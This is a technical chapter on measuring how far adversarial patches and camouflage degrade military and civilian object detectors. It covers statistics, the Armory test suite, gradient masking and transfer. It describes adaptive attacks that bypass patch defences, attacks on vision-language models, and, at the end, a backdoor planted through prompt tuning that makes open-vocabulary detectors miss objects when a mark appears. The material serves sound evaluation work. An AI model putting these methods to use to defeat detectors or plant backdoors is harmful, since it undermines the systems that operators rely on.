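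Different ways of averaging also produce different rates. In tests on radar images, *SAIPAS* (2025) applies the 60/180 definition to each class and then averages the class rates. If the 180 recognised vehicles were 150 trucks and 30 tanks, and camouflage defeated 30 of the trucks and all of the tanks, the class rates would be 20 and 100 per cent. Their average would be 60 per cent, nearly twice the pooled rate.

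Subtracting accuracies with different denominators can produce a number with no clear meaning. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to another testing library, distinguishes "robust" accuracy, calculated over all images (63 per cent here), from "adversarial" accuracy, calculated only over images the model got right before the attack (120/180, or 67 per cent). It suggests subtracting either from clean accuracy to judge robustness. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 23 points, which understates the effect because the model's clean accuracy on those 180 images was 100 per cent rather than 90.

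In the field, testers often can't calculate the 60/180 rate. Woo and Lee note that exact pairs are hard to obtain from the air because the viewpoint, the light and the vehicle's position change between flights. If the testers knew only the totals, 180 and 126, the number of lost vehicles could be anything from 54 (no gains) to 74 (all 20 failures turned into gains), and the attack success rate anything from 30 to 41 per cent. In such a test it is better to report the two accuracies.

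### Misses, wrong classes and false detections

A detector can fail in several ways at once, so testers need a rule for matching its boxes to real objects. Armory's *metrics package* uses intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By default, a predicted box matches a real object if this fraction and the box's score are both above 0.5. The table shows the measures based on this rule, with results from 20 simulated street scenes in which the detector used both colour and depth images.

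| Measure | Formula | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Real objects matched with the right class ÷ all real objects | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Misclassification rate | Real objects matched with a wrong class ÷ all real objects | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Disappearance rate | 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| False detections per image | Boxes that match no real object ÷ number of images | 1.0 | 22.55 |

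Detection probability is the fraction of real targets that the detector finds. If a detection with the wrong class still counts, it equals 1 minus the disappearance rate, so here it fell from 0.97 to 0.79. It does not account for false detections, so a detector that reported a target at every pixel would score 1. In the street scenes, detection probability alone would not have revealed the 22 extra false boxes in each image.

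The disappearance rate does not count objects that are detected but assigned the wrong class, and the misclassification rate can fall because the detector misses more objects. In Armory's test on 15 overhead images, a patch lowered the misclassification rate from 0.03 to zero because the disappearance rate rose from 0.42 to 0.81, leaving far fewer objects to misclassify.

Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects. In the RAND drone test, detectors split a patched Jeep into two objects. If neither box covered enough of the Jeep, the 0.5 rule would count one disappearance and two false detections, although an operator would have seen two boxes on a Jeep. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if no predicted box overlaps the real object at all. This stricter rule is more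 relevant to an operator who needs only a rough location.

False alarm probability is the number of false alarms divided by the number of opportunities for one. The number of opportunities is hard to define, so testers often use the number of target-sized tiles that would cover the image. With 10,000 tiles, the 22.55 false boxes per image would give a false alarm probability of about 0.2 per cent, which can make the problem look minor. A false alarm rate, such as false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre, is easier to interpret. Testers still have to say how they count repeats, because one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second. Very low rates are also hard to verify. According to the textbook chapter, checking a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre would mean establishing what is on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut. None of these measures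 gives the share of reports that are real targets, because that also depends on how common decoys are, which the section on decoys covers.

Most of these measures change with the score threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured attack success against detectors at several thresholds. Success against GDINO-Tiny rose from 4.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.1 to 81 per cent at 0.4, while success against YOLO11s rose from 67 per cent at 0.1 to 84 per cent at 0.7. GDINO-Tiny looks far more robust than YOLO11s at 0.1, but at 0.4 it does about as badly as YOLO11s does at 0.5. Testers should either use the operator's threshold or plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows detection probability against false alarm probability as the threshold varies. Comparing the curves for plain and camouflaged vehicles would show how much the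 camouflage reduces detection probability at the same false alarm probability.

### What mean average precision mixes together

Mean average precision (mAP) does not require a score threshold. For each class, the tester sorts the detector's reports from highest to lowest score. At each report that matches a real target, the tester notes the precision, which is the share of reports up to that point that are correct. Average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real targets, so a missed target adds zero. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. Versions differ in how they smooth the precision values.

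Suppose an image contains four trucks. If one detector's reports, from highest score to lowest, fall on a truck, a truck, a rock and a truck, then the precisions at the three trucks are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69. If a second detector's reports fall on two rocks and then all four trucks, the precisions at the trucks are 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, and the average precision is 0.53. The detector that missed a truck has the higher average precision. That ranking may suit some missions, but readers cannot tell from average precision alone which error occurred.

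In Armory's results for a detector that used only colour images, two computed patches hid similar numbers of objects but had very different effects on mAP. The first lowered the true positive rate from 0.82 to 0.65 and mAP from 0.79 to 0.72, and produced 5 false detections per image. The second lowered the true positive rate to 0.57 and mAP to 0.38, and produced about 43 false detections per image. With the first patch, mAP fell by only 7 points while the true positive rate fell by 17, probably because mAP still gives credit for detections with scores below 0.5, which an operator using that threshold would never see.

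A very low mAP need not mean that objects have disappeared. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of attacks that tamper with a detector's training, reports a case where mAP was below 4 per cent but only 44 per cent of the targeted objects had vanished. Testers who use mAP should also report misses and false detections, as *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) does for radar.

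### Scores and calibration

Some studies measure how far a deception lowers the detector's score. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a defence for aerial car detection, reports the average score over all real cars alongside average precision. Changes in score reveal a weakened detection before it becomes a miss. But an average does not show how many vehicles' scores fell below the operator's threshold, and crossing that threshold matters more than the size of the fall.

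The choice between score and mAP can reverse a ranking of patches. In Woo and Lee's digital comparison of six computed patches, the patch that left the lowest mAP (4 per cent) reduced scores the least (by 54 per cent), while the patch that reduced scores the most (by 86 per cent) came fifth on mAP. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, but this is true only in the loose sense that every computed patch did more damage than the random ones on both.

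Calibration is about whether a score can be read as a probability. Testers group the reports by score, for example all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and compare the average score in each group with the share of reports that were correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average size of this gap, weighted by the number of reports in each group:

Σ (reports in group ÷ all reports) × |average score − share correct|

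The Air Force recogniser that was 90 per cent confident and right about 25 per cent of the time had a gap of about 65 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Deceptions can widen this gap even when they cause few extra errors, and the operator then trusts the wrong reports. A recogniser that scored every camouflaged vehicle 0.63 and was right 63 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also leaves out missed vehicles, because they produce no report.

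Testers also need false contacts in the data. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) compared the confidence of a defended and an undefended system for detecting contacts at sea, and found that the defended system had smaller errors. All the detections in that comparison were genuine, so a system that always reported full confidence would have had no error.

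### How much could be chance

Another 200 pairs of images would give somewhat different numbers. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For a rate *p* measured on *n* images, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 126 out of 200, this gives 56 to 69 per cent.

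Many evaluators use a simpler interval, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). He, Fu and Fu (2023), in *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*, give this formula for recognition rates and say that it needs at least 30 test samples, but later studies show that 30 is too few. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, the simple 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 samples, and less often with fewer. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that this coverage could drop to 60 per cent or lower when true rates were high and there were fewer than 50 samples. Both studies concern language models, but the same arithmetic applies to target recognition. If a recogniser finds 20 trucks out of 20, the simple interval has zero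 width at 100 per cent, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

To test whether camouflage made any difference, the testers can use McNemar's test, which needs only the 66 pairs in which the result changed. If camouflage had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, with about 33 of each expected. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 6 would then be about 3 in a trillion. With 10 losses and 4 gains, the probability would be 18 per cent, and the testers could not rule out chance.

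The test shows an effect but not its size. To estimate the size, the testers can score each pair as 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change, and calculate an interval for the average. This gives a loss of 20 to 34 percentage points. Treating the plain and camouflaged images as two unrelated samples would give 19 to 35, so pairing narrows the interval only slightly here. It narrows it more when the same images tend to be hard with and without the camouflage.

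### Ten vehicles seen twenty times

All of these calculations assume that the 200 pairs are independent, which may not hold if they show only 10 vehicles, each from 20 positions. According to the textbook chapter, target recognition is usually scored by counting the same vehicle in two images as two targets. But if one truck has a badly fitted net, the recogniser may find it from most positions, and the testers will learn little more from those 20 results than from a few.

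The within-vehicle correlation, ρ, measures how similar results for the same vehicle are, as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between vehicles. With *B* views of each vehicle, the variance of the measured rate is about 1 + ρ(*B* − 1) times what it would be for the same number of independent images. This factor is called the design effect. With a correlation of 0.2 and 20 views, it is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. The 200 images then give the same precision as about 200/4.8, or 42, independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens from 56–69 per cent to 48–76 per cent.

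With only 10 vehicles, the estimate of how much vehicles differ is rough. Anglin's simulations show that the interval should allow for this too, by using a larger multiplier that depends on the number of vehicles. The effective sample then shrinks to about 31, and the interval becomes 46 to 78 per cent.

Taking more photographs of the same vehicles would hardly help. With this correlation, images of 10 vehicles can never be equivalent to more than 10/0.2 = 50 independent images, however many are taken. Photographing 40 vehicles from 5 positions each would also take 200 images, but they would be equivalent to about 111 independent ones. Woo and Lee's physical test had 7,351 video frames of three vehicles. If the correlation there was 0.2, those frames were equivalent to at most 15 independent ones.

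The paired test has the same weakness, since the 60 losses might come mostly from a few vehicles. A cautious alternative is to count vehicles rather than images. If accuracy fell on all 10 vehicles, the probability of a result at least this one-sided by chance would be 2 in 1,024. If it fell on 8 and rose on 2, the probability would be 11 per cent, compared with the three in a trillion calculated from images.

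Another common method is the bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws vehicles at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate for each sample, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Drawing whole vehicles rather than images accounts for the clustering, but the method works badly when there are few vehicles. Anglin found that with about 30 items per cluster and fewer than 20 clusters, such intervals contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time.

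*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) applies this bootstrap to only three held-out vehicles. The resulting intervals are too narrow, although the study calls them conservative because they can exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three. With three vehicles, the 95 per cent interval runs from the lowest vehicle's result to the highest. Three vehicles drawn at random all fall on the same side of the wider fleet's median a quarter of the time, so the interval contains that median only 75 per cent of the time.

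In a physical trial in the same study, the decals never succeeded, but their true success rate could still be above zero. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 3 per cent for 100 trials and 63 per cent for three. If a tester takes 100 photographs of three vehicles, the appropriate bound lies between these values because photographs of the same vehicle are not fully independent.

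According to the textbook chapter, confidence bounds on recognition results often lack a rigorous statistical model and apply only to a closed experiment, so even correct bounds cover only the conditions in the test.

### Averages, worst cells and curves

An average over conditions depends on how many images the testers took in each. Yuan and Zhang fixed printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographed them from various distances and angles. The patches succeeded in 45 per cent of the images, but the rate ranged from 0.2 to 67 per cent across eight combinations of distance and angle. Giving each combination equal weight would lower the average to 39 per cent. Because there were only seven objects, some of the variation may also reflect which objects appeared in each combination.

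Their results also show how errors cancel in an average. A simpler simulation, which pasted the patch into images and distorted it to fit the viewpoint, predicted an average success rate of 52 per cent, not far from the real 45 per cent. But for very close, oblique views, it predicted 60 per cent when the real rate was 0.2 per cent.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports results for simulated vehicles by the camera's elevation angle, averaged over all directions around the vehicle. This breakdown showed that the camouflage worked better from higher up, where the tyres were out of sight. Averaging over directions could hide a camouflage pattern that worked from the left side but failed from the right.

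The worst of many small cells scores low partly by chance, so reporting it can be misleading, even though an adversary will look for the recogniser's weakest condition. In the half design for the Ural truck, each deception has 24 cells. If each cell has 20 independent images and the recogniser's true accuracy under attack is 63 per cent in every cell, the probability that at least one cell scores 40 per cent or lower is about 53 per cent. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 20 is 22 to 61 per cent, which wrongly excludes the true accuracy of 63 per cent.

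The best remedy is to photograph the worst cell again and report only the results from the new images. If that is impossible, the testers can widen the interval to allow for having picked the worst of 24 cells, by raising the confidence level from 95 per cent to 1 − 0.05/24, or about 99.8 per cent. The interval for the worst cell then runs from 15 to 71 per cent, because 20 images per cell are too few for a precise estimate.

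A curve often shows more than either an average or a worst case. Suppose two recognisers have these accuracies on striped trucks (again invented):

| Range | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 90% | 70% |
| 200 m | 80% | 65% |
| 300 m | 60% | 60% |
| 400 m | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

B is the better choice for a drone that acquires targets at 300 to 500 metres, although the averages are equal. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends plotting similar curves against attack strength, because results are hard to compare when each study measures success at a single, separately chosen strength. For paint or a patch, strength could be the share of the vehicle it covers. A steep drop at 20 per cent coverage would be more worrying than the same drop at 90 per cent. Some authors summarise such a curve by the area under it, but the area, like an average, does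 not show where the drop occurs, and it depends on where the tester stops the curve.

For video, testers should also report how long failures last, because errors tend to cluster in successive frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measures runs of consecutive frames in which an attack succeeds.

### Composite scores

Buyers choosing between systems often want a single number. The usual approach, described by He and colleagues, is a weighted sum, in which the evaluator multiplies each measure's score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. If the measures are in different units, such as accuracy and false detections per image, a value function first converts each to a common scale. A related tool, the utility function, also accounts for the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

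Which system ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose system A scores 95 for clean accuracy, 50 for accuracy under attack and 90 for avoiding false detections, while system B scores 85, 70 and 80. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A leads by 80.5 to 79.5. Moving 0.1 of the weight from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack puts B ahead by 78 to 76. He and colleagues list the decision-maker's subjective preferences among the basic difficulties of evaluating target recognition, and a weighted sum does not remove them. A one-point lead may also be far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

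A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. With the first set of weights, a system with perfect clean accuracy and no false detections would score 70 even if it recognized no camouflaged vehicles. A buyer can prevent this by requiring a minimum accuracy under attack before calculating the sum.

He and colleagues also describe relation models, which compare systems two at a time and so do not need a value function for each measure. If the system that is better on most measures wins each comparison, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The evaluator then still has to decide which measures matter most.

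## Running a software test suite with simulated attacks

In a software test, a program adds simulated deceptions to stored images and calculates how much worse the recogniser does on them. Testers can run thousands of images this way before painting any real vehicles. One of the best-documented programs is Armory, which came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA research programme. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme was started because defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and because the usual tests of robustness relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. GARD therefore tested defences in scenarios, each with its own data, adversary and limits.

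### The tools and who maintains them

DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Armory, from the contractor Two Six Technologies, runs the test. It takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM started. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supplied datasets, including APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches. Google Research added "test dummies", which are defences with known faults that evaluators can practise on.

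GARD has ended. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory among its testing tools. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Its head said that existing programmes would continue, but its website no longer gives basic details of its priorities and structure.

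The original Armory is no longer under development. Its introductory page, copied in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (*armory-testbed*), directs newcomers to a successor called armory-library. The US Army has partly funded the successor through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme for testing software. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists three contributors over a year and 61 downloads in a month, so public use is small, though the download count would miss copies shared inside military networks. Defence testers can also use HEART, a selection of ART's methods that IBM Research built for JATIC.

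ART has moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes IBM's team as leading its development. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, a security flaw in one component of ART, up to version 1.20.1, can let malicious code hidden in a model file run when the component loads the file for a robustness test. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version in July. Testers should open suppliers' model files only on an isolated machine.

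Like Armory, Dioptra, a test bed from the US standards institute NIST, lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021).

### One run, from scenario file to scores

An Armory run starts with a configuration file, which names the dataset, model, attack, defence and metrics, and sets their options. The tester types one command that includes the file's name. Armory then opens a container, a sealed software environment with fixed versions of the programs it needs, so that another tester can repeat the run on a different computer.

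One scenario uses xView, a public collection of satellite images. Armory's *Scenarios* specifies it as follows.

| Part | xView scenario |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Satellite images 300 to 500 pixels wide, with 62 classes of object |
| Model | Faster R-CNN, a neural-network detector, first trained on everyday photographs and then on xView |
| Adversary's goal | Disable detection |
| Limit on the adversary | One patch, up to about 100 × 100 pixels |
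| Attacks | Masked PGD and Robust DPatch |
| Defence | JPEG compression |
| Measures | mAP, overall and by class, and patch size |

Armory first runs the detector on the unaltered images to get a clean score. The attack then computes a patch and inserts it, and the detector processes the altered images. Masked PGD (projected gradient descent) adjusts the patch's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that increases the detector's error. Robust DPatch works similarly but averages over random changes of view and brightness, so the patch depends less on one exact image.

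To test the defence, the tester repeats both the clean and the attacked run with the defence switched on. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include the part of the pattern that causes the errors. The clean run shows how much the defence reduces performance when there is no attack.

Armory writes the scores to an output folder. It can also save the altered images with their true labels and the model's predictions, which testers need for the paired comparisons described in the previous section. Testers should run the attack several times from different random starting patterns, because one run may fail where another succeeds. Armory's published baselines give a single score for each setting.

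### The 2021 result on satellite images

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* reports these scores from July 2021, on 100 images. The detector is far behind current ones, so the scores are now useful mainly as a worked example.

| Attack | Patch width | mAP, no defence | mAP, JPEG defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Masked PGD | 50 pixels | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 pixels | 0.071 | 0.094 |
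| Masked PGD | 100 pixels | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 pixels | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 pixels | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 pixels | 0.173 | 0.165 |

The 75-pixel Masked PGD patch cut the undefended detector's score by three quarters. The patch covers only 2 to 6 per cent of an image, but it would be about 22 metres wide on the ground if the images keep xView's original resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel.

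The defence lowered clean mAP by 0.052 and, in its best case, raised mAP by only 0.023, against the 75-pixel Masked PGD patch. The defended detector scored lower than the undefended one against four of the six patches. If a share *q* of all images contains the 75-pixel patch, the average score is roughly 0.284 − 0.213*q* without the defence and 0.232 − 0.138*q* with it. Even against this patch, the defence would therefore improve the average only if *q* were above about 0.69. This is a rough guide, because mAP on a mixed set of images is not exactly the average of the two scores.

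The 100-pixel Masked PGD patch did slightly less damage than the 75-pixel one. If the larger patch covers the same area as the smaller one and the attack computes a new patch for each image, the best larger patch should do at least as much damage, because it could contain the smaller patch's pattern and leave the surrounding pixels unchanged. A worse result would then mean that the search stopped before finding the best pattern, which is plausible because the larger patch has nearly twice as many pixels to adjust.

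Chance could explain the gap of only 0.005 just as well. With 62 classes, a change of 0.31 in the average precision of one class would produce it. A rare class may have only a few objects in 100 images, so a single detection could make that much difference. The safest reading is that the damage levelled off near 75 pixels. With the defence on, Robust DPatch shows a larger reversal, from 0.146 at 75 pixels to 0.165 at 100. One rare class could not account for that, so a weak search is the more likely cause. Testers could check this by repeating both sizes on the same images with more search steps and several starting patterns.

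### Hidden objects and invented ones

The xView scores do not show whether the patches hid real objects or created false ones. Armory's later scenarios, which use the driving simulator CARLA, count the two errors separately. In a January 2022 test on ten street scenes with medium-sized patches, mAP fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The detector found 61 per cent of the real objects, compared with 60 per cent before, but false detections rose from about 1 per image to 12.

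In simulated overhead images, a patch did both kinds of damage. The table shows Armory's results on 20 images under the stronger of two attacks. Each cell gives the value without the patch, then with it.

| Detector input | Defence | Objects found and named correctly | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | 68% → 19% | 29% → 80% | 3.1 → 56.1 |
| Colour | JPEG | 54% → no result | 43% → no result | 1.7 → no result |
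| Colour and depth | None | 68% → 41% | 29% → 56% | 2.9 → 29.5 |
| Colour and depth | JPEG | 69% → 47% | 28% → 51% | 1.9 → 25.7 |

Adding depth data roughly halved the damage, although the attack could also alter the depth readings. JPEG compression helped the combined detector a little without lowering its scores on unattacked images. Compression helped more on the street scenes, where the combined detector under a patch attack found 83 per cent of objects instead of 75 and made about 14 false detections per image instead of 23. The same defence can therefore range from useful to harmful depending on the dataset.

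The second row has a gap because the stronger attack needs to calculate how each pixel affects the detector's output, and Armory's version of JPEG compression did not allow that calculation for the colour-only detector. With the defence on, Armory ran only the weaker attack against that detector, and the detector found 45 per cent of the objects. Taken alone, that figure makes the defence look much better than the evidence supports.

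### Printed patches and green screens

APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in ordinary surroundings. The patches are real, but testers cannot change them. Each patch is meant to make a detector report one of ten everyday objects where there is none, so APRICOT tests for false targets, not whether a pattern can hide a vehicle.

In Armory's baseline, the undefended detector reported the patches as their intended objects with an mAP of only 5.7 per cent. JPEG compression lowered this to 4.6 per cent, but also reduced the score for real objects from 8.8 to 7.8 per cent. The patches in APRICOT's photographs can't be redesigned to get round a new defence, so a good result shows only that the defence copes with those 60 patches.

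A second dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, avoids this problem by using green screens. It contains photographs of blank green boards in three shapes, taken in 15 scenes from three distances, heights and angles, with a record of the lighting. A program can then compute a new patch for each detector and defence and draw it onto the board as if it had been printed there. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, Masked PGD patches made the detector report the attacker's intended object in 99 per cent of 100 images, with or without JPEG compression as a defence. Robust DPatch patches succeeded in 56 per cent without compression and 61 per cent with it.

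These results are very different from APRICOT's, but the two sets use different measures, and the green-screen patches were never printed or photographed. The green-screen results show how damaging an attack with full knowledge could be if printing did not degrade the patch.

### When a defence blocks only the search

A defence can make a simulated attack fail without removing the weakness it searches for. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient, which is the calculated effect of small changes to the image. For example, a defence might round every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before the recogniser processes the image. If an attack tests a pixel by raising it from 52 to 53, both values round to 50, the truck's score stays the same, and the attack discards the pixel as useless. Yet a change from 52 to 56 would round to 60 and might lower the score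 a great deal. An adversary who searches differently may find this weakness.

A defence can also look strong because the testers designed their attack for the wrong model. In Armory's scenario for classifying overhead scenes into 45 types, the undefended classifier was right 93 per cent of the time on clean images and 6 per cent when the attack added a faint disturbance to the whole image. JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack to 40 per cent. But Armory computed the disturbance for the undefended classifier, so the 40 per cent applies only to an adversary who does not know about the defence. Compression did not help against a patch even when the patch was computed this way, and accuracy fell from 23 to 21 per cent.

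The choice of attack can matter even more. Another Armory scenario tests a network that recognises human actions in video, with video compression as the defence.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Faint disturbance, about 1 brightness level out of 255 | 0% | 81% |
| The same, about 2 levels | 0% | 47% |
| The same, about 4 levels | 0% | 23% |
| Patch over a tenth of the frame (Masked PGD) | 2% | 1% |

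Compression erases very faint changes, which explains the strong result in the first row. It does almost nothing against a patch, which is much closer to what an adversary could put on a truck.

### Checks on a defence that looks strong

The easiest check is to run the attack for more steps. If accuracy under attack is 60 per cent after 100 steps and 35 per cent after 1,000 (invented figures), the first result overstated the system's robustness because the attack stopped too early. Testers should keep increasing the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. They can also remove all limits on the attack. An attack that can change every pixel by any amount should bring accuracy close to zero, and if it does not, the attack is broken.

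Testers also need several types of attack. On the xView images, testers who used only Robust DPatch at 100 pixels would have measured a loss of 0.111 in mAP, whereas Masked PGD caused a loss of 0.208. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on images of people, using 13 attacks and eleven detectors. With a defence called SAC, which finds patches and covers them up, average precision was between 52 and 70 per cent on five types of patch but only 4 per cent on another. After they retrained SAC on a wider collection of patches that still excluded this type, average precision on it rose to 71 per cent.

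The testers should also attack the same defended system with only black-box access. A white-box adversary, who has full access, can do everything that a black-box adversary can, so the white-box attack should do at least as much damage. If it does less, its search is failing, probably because the defence masks the gradient. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) introduces a suitable black-box attack, which needs only the detector's scores and works within a fixed number of queries.

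The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a specific defence. If rounding or compression blocks the gradient, testers can calculate the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step, then score the result against the real defence. If the defence removes patches with abrupt colour changes, they can search for smooth patches. Zheng and colleagues found that smooth patches worked against a defence called LGS, and that adaptive attacks easily bypassed another called SAC.

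Two other defences, PAD and DIFFender, held up better. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the model inside PAD and the randomness in DIFFender, both of which make an attack difficult to compute. An effective patch may still exist, even if it is hard to find. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a drone. Zmask and Jedi are better in principle because they look for properties that a patch seems to need in order to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an adversary who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. Against ordinary patches, though, Zmask and Jedi were among the three weakest of the nine defences in the main comparison.

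A detector retrained on adversarial patches also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, because the adversary can compute new patches against it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeats this cycle of attack and retraining with YOLOv10. Retraining alone did not protect the detector well enough, and patches from later rounds worked better against other detectors than those from earlier rounds.

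Testers can check their attacks by running them against Google's test dummies, which are defences known to be broken. If the attacks fail against one of these, a good result for a new defence is no evidence that it works.

### From a surrogate to an unseen model

A pattern computed on a surrogate often works on the real model too, because networks trained on similar images depend on similar features. Researchers call this transfer. To measure it, testers compute the pattern on one model and test it unchanged on others, using a pattern of the same kind that was not computed on any model as a control.

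*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a June 2026 preprint from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies this method to clothing. Its patterns look like military splinter camouflage, with irregular polygons in a fixed set of colours. The program changes only the arrangement of the polygons. The controls were three random arrangements for each of five palettes.

The computed patterns had little effect when the program pasted them onto people as simple squares. Average precision was 0.39–0.42, compared with 0.45 for random patterns. When the patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people, average precision fell from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29. The effect persisted when the program put the same people in front of new backgrounds.

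The researchers computed every pattern on a single detector, YOLOv10b, and then tested the patterns on versions 9 to 12 of the YOLO family. Average precision was on average 0.37 lower than with random patterns, and the drop ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e, the most robust model, to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. Some small models seemed robust only because their precision was already low with random patterns, which left less room for it to fall.

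This is good evidence that attacks transfer between closely related detectors, but much weaker evidence that they would transfer to a military recogniser. All the YOLO models were trained on the same public collection of photographs, and the average includes models from the same version as the surrogate. The results also come from only one surrogate, which the study gives as a reason for caution.

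The patterns might not work in the field, because their effect depends heavily on their colours, which dye, dirt and evening light all change. Replacing the palette removed nearly all the effect, and changing a single colour could raise average precision by about 0.17. The researchers "explicitly do not claim physical stealth", and they leave printing, colour calibration, the folding of cloth and human observers to controlled studies.

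### Detectors that take instructions in words

Newer systems can look for objects outside a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever object the user names, and a vision-language model answers written questions about an image, including where something is. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, from October 2026, compares both with ordinary detectors. For each of eleven models, the researchers used full access to the model to compute an adversarial patch, then digitally placed it on a person's torso. They counted an attack as successful only if the model still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch, which excluded cases where covering the torso was enough to hide the person.

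The vision-language models failed on 9 to 58 per cent of these images, and the detectors on 18 to 78 per cent. A model's type was a poor predictor of its robustness, and the kind of error it made was linked more closely to its output format than to its type. The table shows the share of images with each result for five of the models.

| Model | Type | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures |
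|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Ordinary detector | 72.8% | 0% | 5.5% | 78.3% |
| GDINO-Base | Open-vocabulary detector | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 20.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a special marker that a box follows, and the patch can make it leave out the box by suppressing that marker. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it detects an object, so the patch can only move the box. The errors can also change with the scene. On street images from a different dataset, InternVL3-2B seldom left out the box but put it in the wrong place 29.5 per cent of the time.

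The study treats a misplaced box as more dangerous than a missing one because other software can detect when the model has returned nothing. That holds for the study's images, which each contain exactly one person, so an empty result is always an error. But when a drone flies over a road that may or may not have a truck on it, an empty result could mean either that the road is empty or that the model missed a truck.

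The low failure rates may be misleading too. The attack only tried to stop the models from producing a box, which is a poor way to attack a model that always writes one. The MiniCPM-V 4.6 result also depended heavily on the wording of the request. The model failed on 9 per cent of images with the wording used to compute the patch, but on 43 per cent with the same patch and a close paraphrase. Testers of such a system therefore need to use the operator's exact wording and several variants of it.

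*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) shows that someone who tampers with an open-vocabulary detector while adapting it to a new task can make it miss or misname objects whenever a chosen mark appears. A test that uses patches computed after training could easily miss this kind of backdoor, because the detector performs normally until the mark is in view.

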